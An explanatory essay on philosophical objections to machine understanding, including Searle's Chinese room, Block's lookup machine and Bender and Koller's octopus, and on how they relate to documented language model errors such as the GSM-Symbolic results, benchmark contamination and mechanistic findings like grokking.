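# Philosophical objections to machine understanding and what they explain about language model failures

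## What understanding could mean, and how a language model works

Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained to predict the next piece of text. Philosophers and linguists have argued that these systems do not mean what they write, do not understand it, do not reason, and cannot take responsibility for their words as a person can. Some of these arguments are decades older than the chatbots. Researchers have also documented many errors, including invented facts and failures on puzzles that look easy, and critics often cite these as proof of the objections. Whether they prove anything depends on what the objector means by "understanding" and on what caused the errors.

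### From text to chatbot

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the network learns the features it uses from examples, without hand-written instructions.

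Text enters the network as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A program called a tokenizer cuts up the text, and the cuts need not follow a word's meaning. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann's *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and passes on the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of values that can encode what the token might mean, and processes the vectors in a stack of layers. In these layers, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

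The first and longest stage of training is pretraining. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, write its objective as a sum over all positions *i* in the training text, which the algorithm makes as large as it can by changing the weights Θ:

Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position *i*, and *k* is the number of earlier tokens the model takes into account. Suppose the next word in the text is "Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.5 adds about −0.7 to the sum, and a model that gave it 0.01 adds about −4.6, so a worse prediction lowers the sum more. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. The text runs to trillions of tokens, and pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

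Language models are pretrained to predict the next token, and people often dismiss them by saying that they "just" do this. That description leaves open what a network must compute to predict well. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) points out that continuing "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic task, and that finishing a syllogism about Socrates and mortality is a logical one. A model may fail to learn arithmetic or logic from such examples, but nothing in the training objective prevents it from learning them.

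To produce text, software picks one token using the probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. It can always pick the most likely token or draw one at random, in which case the same question may get different answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, therefore distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from any one sample of it. A screenshot of a bad answer shows one sample. Lin also rejects the idea that a model is a table of stored completions. Models do reproduce some passages word for word, but most of their output recombines patterns from many sources. The weights stay fixed while people use the model, so anything it carries over from earlier in a conversation must be in its current input or in separate storage that the product feeds back to it.

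A pretrained model continues text, which is of limited use to someone who wants a question answered, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. They first train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. Many then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's outputs, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the language model until its outputs score well. For mathematics and programming, a program can replace the raters by checking whether the answer is right or the code works and returning a reward of, say, +1 or −1. Human ratings train the model towards answers people approve of, while automatic checks train it towards answers that pass the check. Both change the weights that hold the model's knowledge, and Lin warns against imagining a neutral model underneath with a removable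 filter on top.

Checkable rewards are central to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, explain why writing out these steps helps. Theoretical work has shown that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Each token it writes brings another pass, which can use the results of earlier ones. Letting a model write more before answering can therefore be enough for it to solve a problem it would otherwise fail.

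Developers can also connect a model to tools. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agent as a model plus a "harness", code that treats some of the model's outputs as commands, carries them out (by searching the web or running a program, for example) and adds the results to the model's next input. The harness can matter more than the model itself. Lin cites GeneGPT, a model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

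By late 2025 the leading systems built in this way matched or exceeded experts on standard tests in many professional and scientific subjects, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Van Duijn and colleagues say that current models can pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text. At the end of 2026 agents often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In mathematics, Lin reports that AlphaEvolve, a search system guided by a language model, has improved on the best-known solutions to several of the 67 problems it was applied to. Strong systems still get some simple things wrong, but many of the best-known failures come from models that developers have since replaced, and results about GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 may not hold for current models. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a contribution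 to a debate among linguists and cognitive scientists, concedes that earlier models often relied on shallow heuristics that led to errors. It denies that today's models rely purely on such heuristics, and finds it hard to maintain that frontier models "do not understand language at all".

### Two scientists and a falling object

Whether they are right depends in part on what "understand" means. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers in cognitive science, philosophy, computer science and psychology, treats understanding as a relation between a system S and a target T. On this approach, "Do language models understand language?" is too loose a question, because it doesn't specify which system is meant or whether "language" means English syntax, the meanings of words, or what a speaker is trying to convey.

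Their main example has two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of observed distances for a limited set of times. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time. On one test, LOOK-UP gives the right answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%. EQUATION does worse because its formula ignores air resistance, which affects real measurements.

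Dr Benchmark holds that test performance is at least part of what understanding is, and concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode treats the scores as only indirect evidence, and thinks EQUATION has the deeper understanding because it contains the relationship between time and distance, which the table leaves implicit at best. The two agree about both scores and about how both systems work, so running the same test again would not settle their disagreement, which is about what constitutes understanding and what is only a sign of it.

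Dr Decode holds what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, which says that understanding consists in what a system has inside. Many researchers who hold this view look for a world model, an internal structure that mirrors how some part of the world works and that the system uses. The system must use the structure because a person whose brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but who kept misapplying it would hardly count as understanding the law. Van Duijn and colleagues make a similar point about research on networks. A probe, a small program trained to read information off a network's internal activity, may find information that the network never uses. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the output changes to match. Such experiments are part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained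 network.

On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do. Dr Benchmark's version is crude, and a defender of the account can easily improve it by testing systems on new cases. With *g* at 9.8 metres per second squared, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres for a fall of 2.5 seconds. If the table has rows only for whole seconds, LOOK-UP returns nothing. A test of generalisation therefore favours EQUATION without anyone inspecting how either system works. The difficulty for this account is deciding how far the ability extends. Good predictions in a vacuum might show an understanding of falling objects, or only of falling objects in a vacuum, and a finite set of tests will not settle which.

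Either account can also require that a system have the right history or the right experience. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has come to know a patient called Alex over many conversations. It has never met a second Alex, who is so similar that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Many people would say that it understands only the first Alex, though the two cases differ only in their history. Grounding is whatever connects words or internal states to the things they are about, and much of the argument about it is over whether text written by people who have seen strawberries gives a model the right sort of history with strawberries. As for experience, a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter "you don't know what love is" means that the girl hasn't experienced love, even if she can define it.

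These requirements are less helpful for the falling objects. If LOOK-UP's entries came from real measurements, it has a good historical connection to its target, though that target may be only objects falling through air on Earth, not gravity in general. The requirement of experience doesn't readily distinguish the two systems.

Chen and colleagues also distinguish four levels at which one can specify the system. A base system is a general technique or architecture, as in "Do transformer-based language models understand language?" A trained system is one finished product of that technique, such as GPT-4. An embedded system is a trained system that can draw on something else while it runs, such as a search engine or a person who prompts it step by step. A distributed system is the whole ensemble, model and person together, and the understanding need not reside in any one part. One can similarly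 ask whether the scientific community understands something that no single scientist does.

A conclusion about one of these levels may not hold at another. An error by GPT-4 without tools is a fact about one trained system, and applying it to transformers in general or to a newer model with a code interpreter requires further argument. Similarly, a larger system's success does not show that the bare model could do the same. Van Duijn and colleagues mention the cooperative card game Hanabi, where language models failed to coordinate until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and verification, after which they played reasonably well. Commercial products make the levels harder to tell apart, since what looks like one model may pass each question to one of several.

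### In-principle and behavioural objections

Objections to machine understanding differ in what would count against them. An in-principle objection, such as John Searle's 1980 argument, holds that no performance, however good, would show understanding. A behavioural objection predicts that the lack of understanding will show in particular errors. Both can appear in the same paper, sometimes in the same paragraph, and it is easy to shift from one to the other without noticing.

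The requirements of history and experience tend to produce in-principle objections. Grzankowski and colleagues give a simple example: pain can occur only in a system with a body, but a language model produces its outputs by matrix multiplication, a disembodied process, so nothing the model does could show that it feels pain. A critic can dispute the premises, but neither the model's mistakes nor its successes have any bearing on them.

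A little probability theory shows why. When a model fails a test, the odds that it lacks understanding should change as follows:

odds after = odds before × P(failure | no understanding) / P(failure | understanding)

An in-principle objection allows that a system could behave perfectly and understand nothing. Its defenders therefore have no grounds for saying that a failure is more likely if the objection is correct than if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio stays at 1, so the failure is not evidence either way. The objection may still be correct, but it does not explain why a model makes one error and not another. Defenders who count errors as confirmation must also accept that the objection loses support when a later model stops making them. A behavioural objection does put the ratio above 1 for specific kinds of error, so it can gain or lose support in this way.

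How far above 1 is another matter, because people who understand also make mistakes. Suppose that nine in ten of those who lack a concept get a question wrong, against one in ten of those who have it. A wrong answer then multiplies the odds by nine. If the question is a trick that catches eight in ten of those who have the concept, the multiplier is 1.125, which is close to no evidence at all. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

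Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion, and nobody concludes from it that people cannot reason. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to a well-known failure of language models. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says that the injured boy is "my son"; the expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models have given that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died. Grzankowski and colleagues admit that people are less prone to this particular slip, but in both cases a familiar question seems to call up its familiar answer too quickly.

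Grzankowski and colleagues call the general form of the argument from errors the robustness strategy. A system with some capacity should succeed at every task for which that capacity is enough. If it fails at one of them, the capacity becomes a worse explanation of its successes elsewhere, and we should be less confident that the system has it. In their example, a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but performs at chance on everyone else's, so she may have memorised the tutor's questions. They accept this reasoning as one way to learn about a model. It is sound unless something other than a missing capacity explains the error equally well.

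Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what a system does on a given occasion. A student who cheats can pass an exam without knowing the material, and one who knows the material can panic and fail. Language models can also fail for reasons other than a lack of competence. The standard example is the request to count the letter *r* in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as "str", "aw" and "berry", with no direct access to the letters, which makes the error more a problem with the input than with counting.

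Millière and Rathkopf collect cases in which researchers tested for such obstacles. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested models' sensitivity to grammar in two ways. They asked models which of two sentences was better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and they compared the probabilities the models assigned to each. The models often did better on the second test, so some of their apparent failures at grammar came from difficulty answering questions about it. In another case, researchers had found that people did better than models on sentences with deeply nested clauses. Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

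If every failure were excused like this, the behavioural objection would be as untestable as the other kind. Researchers can guard against that by removing the supposed obstacle and testing again, as Lampinen did, but this does not always settle the dispute. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that models could match people on puzzles of the form "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and took the resulting drop in performance as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a code interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf lean towards this reply. They grant that people also have to count, but people can look back at the shuffled alphabet and seem to have less trouble counting.

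Success needs the same scrutiny, since the test questions may have been in the model's training data. A giant table of memorised sums would pass many arithmetic tests, but Millière and Rathkopf deny that it would be competent at addition. Chen and colleagues raise a related worry about the American bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in the top 10%. A high score is good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because people who score well usually also have relevant experience and can handle cases the exam left out. GPT-4 had no experience of legal practice, and the exam could not show whether it could handle those other cases.

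## The Chinese room and the giant lookup table

In the early 1980s, two American philosophers used imaginary machines to argue that giving the right answers is not enough for understanding or intelligence. John Searle argued that no program is enough for understanding, whatever it does. Ned Block argued that a machine could hold a perfect conversation without any intelligence by looking up every reply. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but only Block's suggests an experiment.

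### Searle's room

Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980) targeted programs that answered questions about stories. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written such programs. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying, they could infer that he did not eat it, although the story leaves this out. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story, and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle called this view strong AI. He had no objection to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying the mind.

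Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He uses the rules to choose which symbols to hand back in response to others, identifying them only by their shapes. The people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers, but he knows none of this. In time the rules become so good, and he so practised, that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

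One can set the argument out as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program such that anything that runs it thereby understands Chinese.
2. Whatever that program is, Searle could run it by following its rules by hand.
3. Searle would not understand Chinese by doing so.
4. So there is no such program, and strong AI is false.

Searle's explanation is that programs work on symbols by their form alone. They have syntax, rules for combining shapes, but no semantics, nothing that makes the shapes mean anything. They therefore lack intentionality, the feature of a belief or desire that makes it about something. Searle accepted that machines can think, since he regarded the brain as one, and he allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers might think too. He denied only that running a program could be enough by itself, just as simulating a rainstorm on a computer doesn't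 make anyone wet.

According to the systems reply, premise 3 is true but irrelevant. The man is only one part of what runs the program, and the understanding belongs to the whole distributed system of man, rulebook and scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. A defender can say that he now has a second subsystem in his head, and that this one does understand. Searle replied that the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. The only reason to credit the Chinese subsystem with more is that it produces the right answers, and the two sides disagree about whether right answers are enough.

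That complaint is fair, but it applies to Searle as well. The man finds no understanding of Chinese in himself, but this does not show that nothing he is running understands it. To conclude that, Searle has to assume that the man's point of view is the one that counts, which the systems reply denies.

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causal connections with real things. Searle noted that this concedes that cognition is not only symbol manipulation. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and his job hasn't changed. Searle is again looking for understanding in what the man inside knows, whereas supporters of the reply care about the connection between the symbol and the hamburger, which exists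 whether or not the man knows of it. The octopus case in the next section bears more directly on whether such connections supply meaning, which is the question of grounding.

Supporters of the brain-simulator reply imagine a program that copies every neuron firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is answering questions about a story. They argue that if this program doesn't understand Chinese, there is no reason to say that the speaker does. Searle replaced the program with a system of water pipes in which each connection stands for a synapse. A man looks up which valves to open, and Chinese answers come out. Searle said that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes reproduce the formal pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states. He did not say what that power is. He left it to science to determine which other materials might have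 it, just as science would determine whether photosynthesis could run on a different chemistry.

Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so his argument does not depend on the room making mistakes. He also granted that it would be rational to attribute a mind to a robot that behaved just like a person, until we learned that a program accounted for its behaviour. When critics objected that we have only behaviour to judge other people by too, he replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they have minds, not how we know they have them. His objection is therefore one of principle, and a language model's exam results, good or bad, are no evidence for or against it.

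### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues against defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition improves on the Turing test, which depends on how gullible the judge is. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which imitated a psychiatrist with a few keyword-based tricks, had already fooled people in short conversations.

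Block asked readers to consider every conversation that people could type in an hour. Since English has a finite number of words, the number of such conversations is finite too. A large team of programmers picks out those in which one party always replies sensibly and records them on tape. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge then types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

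This machine meets the definition of intelligence, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves all come from the grandmasters.

Nobody could build the full machine. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that a definition fails if a counterexample is even logically possible.

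Block's argument applies only to machines that look up their answers, whereas Searle's applies to every program. Block expected that an intelligent machine, if anyone built one, would have mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he was willing to credit the intelligence to the machine itself. To apply his objection to a language model, one has to show that the model works like the lookup table.

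The tape covers every possible question, so Block's machine would pass any test of conversation. A real system has limited storage, and whatever it has not stored it must work out or get wrong. LOOK-UP, the table of falling times in the previous section, has this weakness for times between its rows. A language model that mostly retrieved its answers should likewise do well on familiar problems and badly on altered versions of them. Block did not make this prediction, which comes from adding a storage limit to his idea. One reply to him, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes even the original example, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence.

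### Familiar problems with new numbers

Researchers had a practical reason to run such a test. Many benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models, are public, and models train on huge amounts of public text, so a model may have already seen the questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes two forms of this problem, which is called contamination. In test-data contamination, the training data includes the test questions or near copies of them, so the test measures memory. In task contamination, the model has trained on other questions from the same benchmark. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason through the fourth, while one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next more by habit than by reasoning.

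The benchmark GSM8K contains over 8,000 school word problems, of which 1,319 form the test set. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of the test problems into templates, with variables in place of the names and numbers and conditions to keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each, 5,000 problems in all, and tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples before each question. They also made harder versions with one or two extra clauses that changed the calculation. For a last set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but makes no difference to the answer. The scores of five of the models, in per cent, were as follows:

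| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two further clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some test problems had leaked into the training data, and hypothesised that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. They also likened the difference between comprehension and pattern-matching to the Chinese room. The comparison doesn't support their case, because Searle's man would have answered the altered problems as well as any native speaker. The models they hypothesise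 are much closer to Block's machine with a limited tape.

The evidence from new names and numbers is weaker than it first looked. GPT-4o's score barely changed, and Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that some critics consider more suitable. In May 2026, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* re-evaluated 20 models and found a significant effect in only eight. The new versions of the problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which partly or fully explained the decline in several cases. Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this and judged that the models could handle arithmetic with numbers that large. Among the models whose decline held up, the re-evaluation found causes including weak arithmetic and losing track of which quantity belonged to what. Only two models seemed to rely purely on patterns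 learnt from their training data.

The effect of irrelevant clauses is far too large to dismiss in this way. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Another problem gives today's prices for some school supplies and adds that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90. Showing the models eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause did not generally restore their accuracy, though a few of the weaker models improved a lot.

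Retrieval from a table does not explain these answers very well. The models doubled 44 correctly and carried the new numbers through the whole calculation, which a store of old answers could not have done. They went wrong by subtracting in response to a remark about size, perhaps because similar remarks in the training data did require subtraction, as Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest. This is a bad problem-solving habit that people may share, since school problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, but the study gives no human scores for comparison.

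Later models seem less prone to this habit. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) started from the same 100 problems and altered them in seven ways, each at several strengths. Irrelevant context caused a collapse in only one of the models tested, GPT-4o-mini, a small model also in the 2024 study. The stronger models also handled most changes of wording and format. Retrieval explains new results, such as AlphaEvolve's in mathematics, even less well, although a search program did part of that work.

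Contamination remains a problem, and the tests for it have become more elaborate. A model that has memorised a problem might still solve an altered version by writing out its steps, so *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) cuts off the written steps and asks for the answer at once. A model that can then answer the original problem, but not the same problem with new numbers, has probably memorised the original. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) keeps the GSM8K problems as they are and redefines the arithmetic signs in each one. If "+" now means "add, then subtract 2", 20 + 20 is 38, and a remembered answer of 40 is wrong. A failure on this version is hard to interpret because, as with the shuffled alphabet in the previous section, the alteration makes the task harder as well as removing the chance to remember the answer.

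*ReverseMath* (2026), which tests models on pairs of problems with the same story but a different unknown, cites evidence that memorisation and real reasoning may coexist in one model. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at how the model produced an answer, not only at the answer itself.

### Inside a network that learns to add

Block's objection is about internal processing, and mechanistic interpretability offers a way to check it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) sorts findings from this research into three tiers. It starts from the idea, common in philosophy, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect.

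At the lowest tier, conceptual understanding, a model connects many descriptions of a thing to a single internal representation, which researchers call a feature. Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that became active when the bridge was mentioned in various languages or shown in a picture. The feature also affected what the model wrote. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The middle tier, state-of-the-world understanding, consists of links between features that match facts, such as the link between the bridge and San Francisco. It also includes tracking a changing situation, as a model called Othello-GPT does with a game board. The highest tier, principled understanding, requires a compact procedure that produces a class of facts, so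 that the model no longer has to store them one by one.

The clearest example of the highest tier is a very small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 such sums. The researchers trained the network on some of them, with their answers, but did not give it the rule.

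The model first memorised the training examples, so it soon got all of them right but did badly on sums it had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on unseen sums rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Grokking happened only when the training also penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions.

Nanda's group then worked out what the network had learnt. It places each number on a circle, as an angle, and adds numbers by adding their angles. For a whole number *k*, called the frequency, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represents a number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on the circle. To add *b*, it combines the coordinates according to the school formulas for adding angles:

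cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

The network then scores each possible answer *c* as cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). For 55 + 71 and *c* = 13, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, so the angle is *k* full turns of the circle and the score is 1, the highest possible. The network doesn't need to divide or take a remainder, because a full turn brings the angle back to the start.

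A single circle is not precise enough. With *k* = 1, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer, 13. With *k* = 20, the score of 14 falls to 0.44, but now 30 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from both circles gives 13 a total of 2, compared with about 1.44 for 14 and 1.58 for 30. These two frequencies are only an illustration. The trained network combined five, so that only the right answer scored highly on every circle.

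To see how the change happened, the researchers switched off the circuit that did the trigonometry at various points in training and, in a separate experiment, switched off everything else. They found that the circuit had been forming while the network still seemed to be only memorising. The final jump in accuracy came when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. The network got all its training examples right both before and after the change, so a test on those alone could not have distinguished a lookup table from an algorithm. Block was right that very different processes can produce the same answers, but in this case a test on unseen sums was enough to reveal the difference.

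Full-sized models are messier. Beckmann and Queloz describe them as a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very uneven quality that run in parallel with little central control. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at roughly 92 while others work out its last digit, and together they give 95. Sometimes a poor mechanism overrides a good one. Researchers found a circuit that handled the logical form of syllogisms correctly, but the model was still less likely to accept a valid argument when its conclusion was absurd, such as that some apples are institutions. When researchers in another experiment removed the weights that matter only for particular inputs, the model lost much of its ability to recite text and answer questions from memory, but its logical reasoning stayed largely intact. Such a model partly resembles Block's machine, but it also has mechanisms that work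 quite differently.

Beckmann and Queloz grant that people also use shortcuts, but people can notice a shortcut and override it with a principle. They worry about how far to trust a model, because success on a wide range of questions does not show whether it used a principle or many shortcuts. Even where researchers have found a sound circuit, a cruder mechanism may outweigh it on the next question.

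A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that it amounts to meaning. The adding network receives 113 arbitrary tokens. If we read them as positions on a dial, the same weights would compute rotations, and nothing inside the network makes numbers the correct reading. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a similar worry that a feature which becomes active whenever the bridge comes up may correlate with the bridge without being about it. They answer that the feature also helps to produce the model's output, and that training selected it for doing so. On some theories this gives it the function of representing the bridge, and then a model that calls itself the bridge has misapplied it. Searle would not have accepted this. He said that his water pipes understand nothing, even though they have all the formal structure of a Chinese speaker's brain, so finding more structure inside language models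 cannot answer his objection.

For the same reason, his argument has no bearing on the errors in school arithmetic. Block's idea, with a storage limit added, predicted that changing the numbers in the problems would lower accuracy, and it did for a minority of the models in the re-evaluation. Calling the kiwi mistake "retrieval" does not explain it, because the models worked out a new answer and got it wrong.

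## An octopus that learns English from text alone

Searle stipulated that his room's answers were as good as a native speaker's. Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, and that a sufficiently sensitive test would reveal this failure. Their objection, unlike Searle's, is therefore partly about behaviour, so later models could prove it wrong.

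### Two islanders and an eavesdropper

Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands. Each finds a telegraph left by earlier visitors, and they begin to exchange messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A accurately. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A, pretending to be B.

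Small talk goes well, because a reply only has to fit what came before. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks how to improve it. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it can't build the catapult. It may have noticed that messages about mangos and nails look similar to this one, and that B often answered those with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has nothing useful to offer. Bender and Koller say that O would fail the Turing test at this point if A lived long enough to notice.

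The argument behind the story depends on three definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve, such as informing someone or getting something done, and it concerns something outside language: someone who says "Open the window!" has a window in mind. Meaning is a relation between the two:

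M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. M contains each pair (*e*, *i*) in which people can use the expression *e* to convey the intent *i*, and understanding *e* means working out *i*. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning *s*, which is the same on every occasion. If a guest says "It's cold in here", the conventional meaning concerns the temperature. The host also needs to know something about the situation to work out that the guest wants the window shut.

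Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. Its training data contains expressions but no intents or conventional meanings, so they conclude that it cannot learn how expressions relate to either, however much text it is trained on. They argue likewise that a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but on nothing that shows what the programs do, could not learn to run one.

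Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller granted that a learner could get part of Java's meaning from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. This concession is significant because written English contains something similar, such as instructions followed by an account of what happened when someone tried them. Bender and Koller also accepted that a system could learn some meaning from photographs or records of people interacting. Most current chatbots have trained on images or human ratings as well as text, so the argument does not strictly apply to them.

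*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) raised the underlying worry earlier, about programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. Suppose you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more Chinese words, so you would never find out what any of them meant. Someone who already spoke another language might manage it, as people who decipher ancient scripts do, but Harnad thought it impossible for a learner with no first language. He asked how symbols could mean something to the system itself, and not only to the people who read them.

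Harnad answered that some words must connect to the senses. A person who sees enough horses learns which features reliably distinguish them from donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name for things with those features. People can then learn other words from descriptions, so someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a book. Harnad thought neural networks might be good at learning such features.

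### Does meaning need contact with the world?

People understand many words without having anything to point to. "Justice" has no visible referent, and a perpetual motion machine cannot exist. There is no king of San Francisco, but we can still discuss where he would live. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, use such examples to argue that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. Piantadosi and Hill instead favor conceptual role theory, which holds that a concept gets its meaning mostly from its relations to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. A stamp made of glass would still be a stamp if people used it this way.

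Piantadosi and Hill think that a model can learn such relations from text because human concepts shaped the text, much as we can learn about gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produced them. They cite an experiment in which a model trained on text recovered important parts of the structure of colour space, which captures how similar colours are to one another. In another, a few examples linking words to real things were enough to align a model's internal structure with the real one. They accept that the octopus could not find a coconut, but they say it lacks only part of the concept, just as people lacked part of the concept of water before they knew that water was H₂O, even though the word already meant something.

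Relations among concepts may still not determine what the concepts refer to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have drawn the same conclusions from sentences about "water". Yet the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. Putnam's view, externalism, is that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's head, such as the history of the word.

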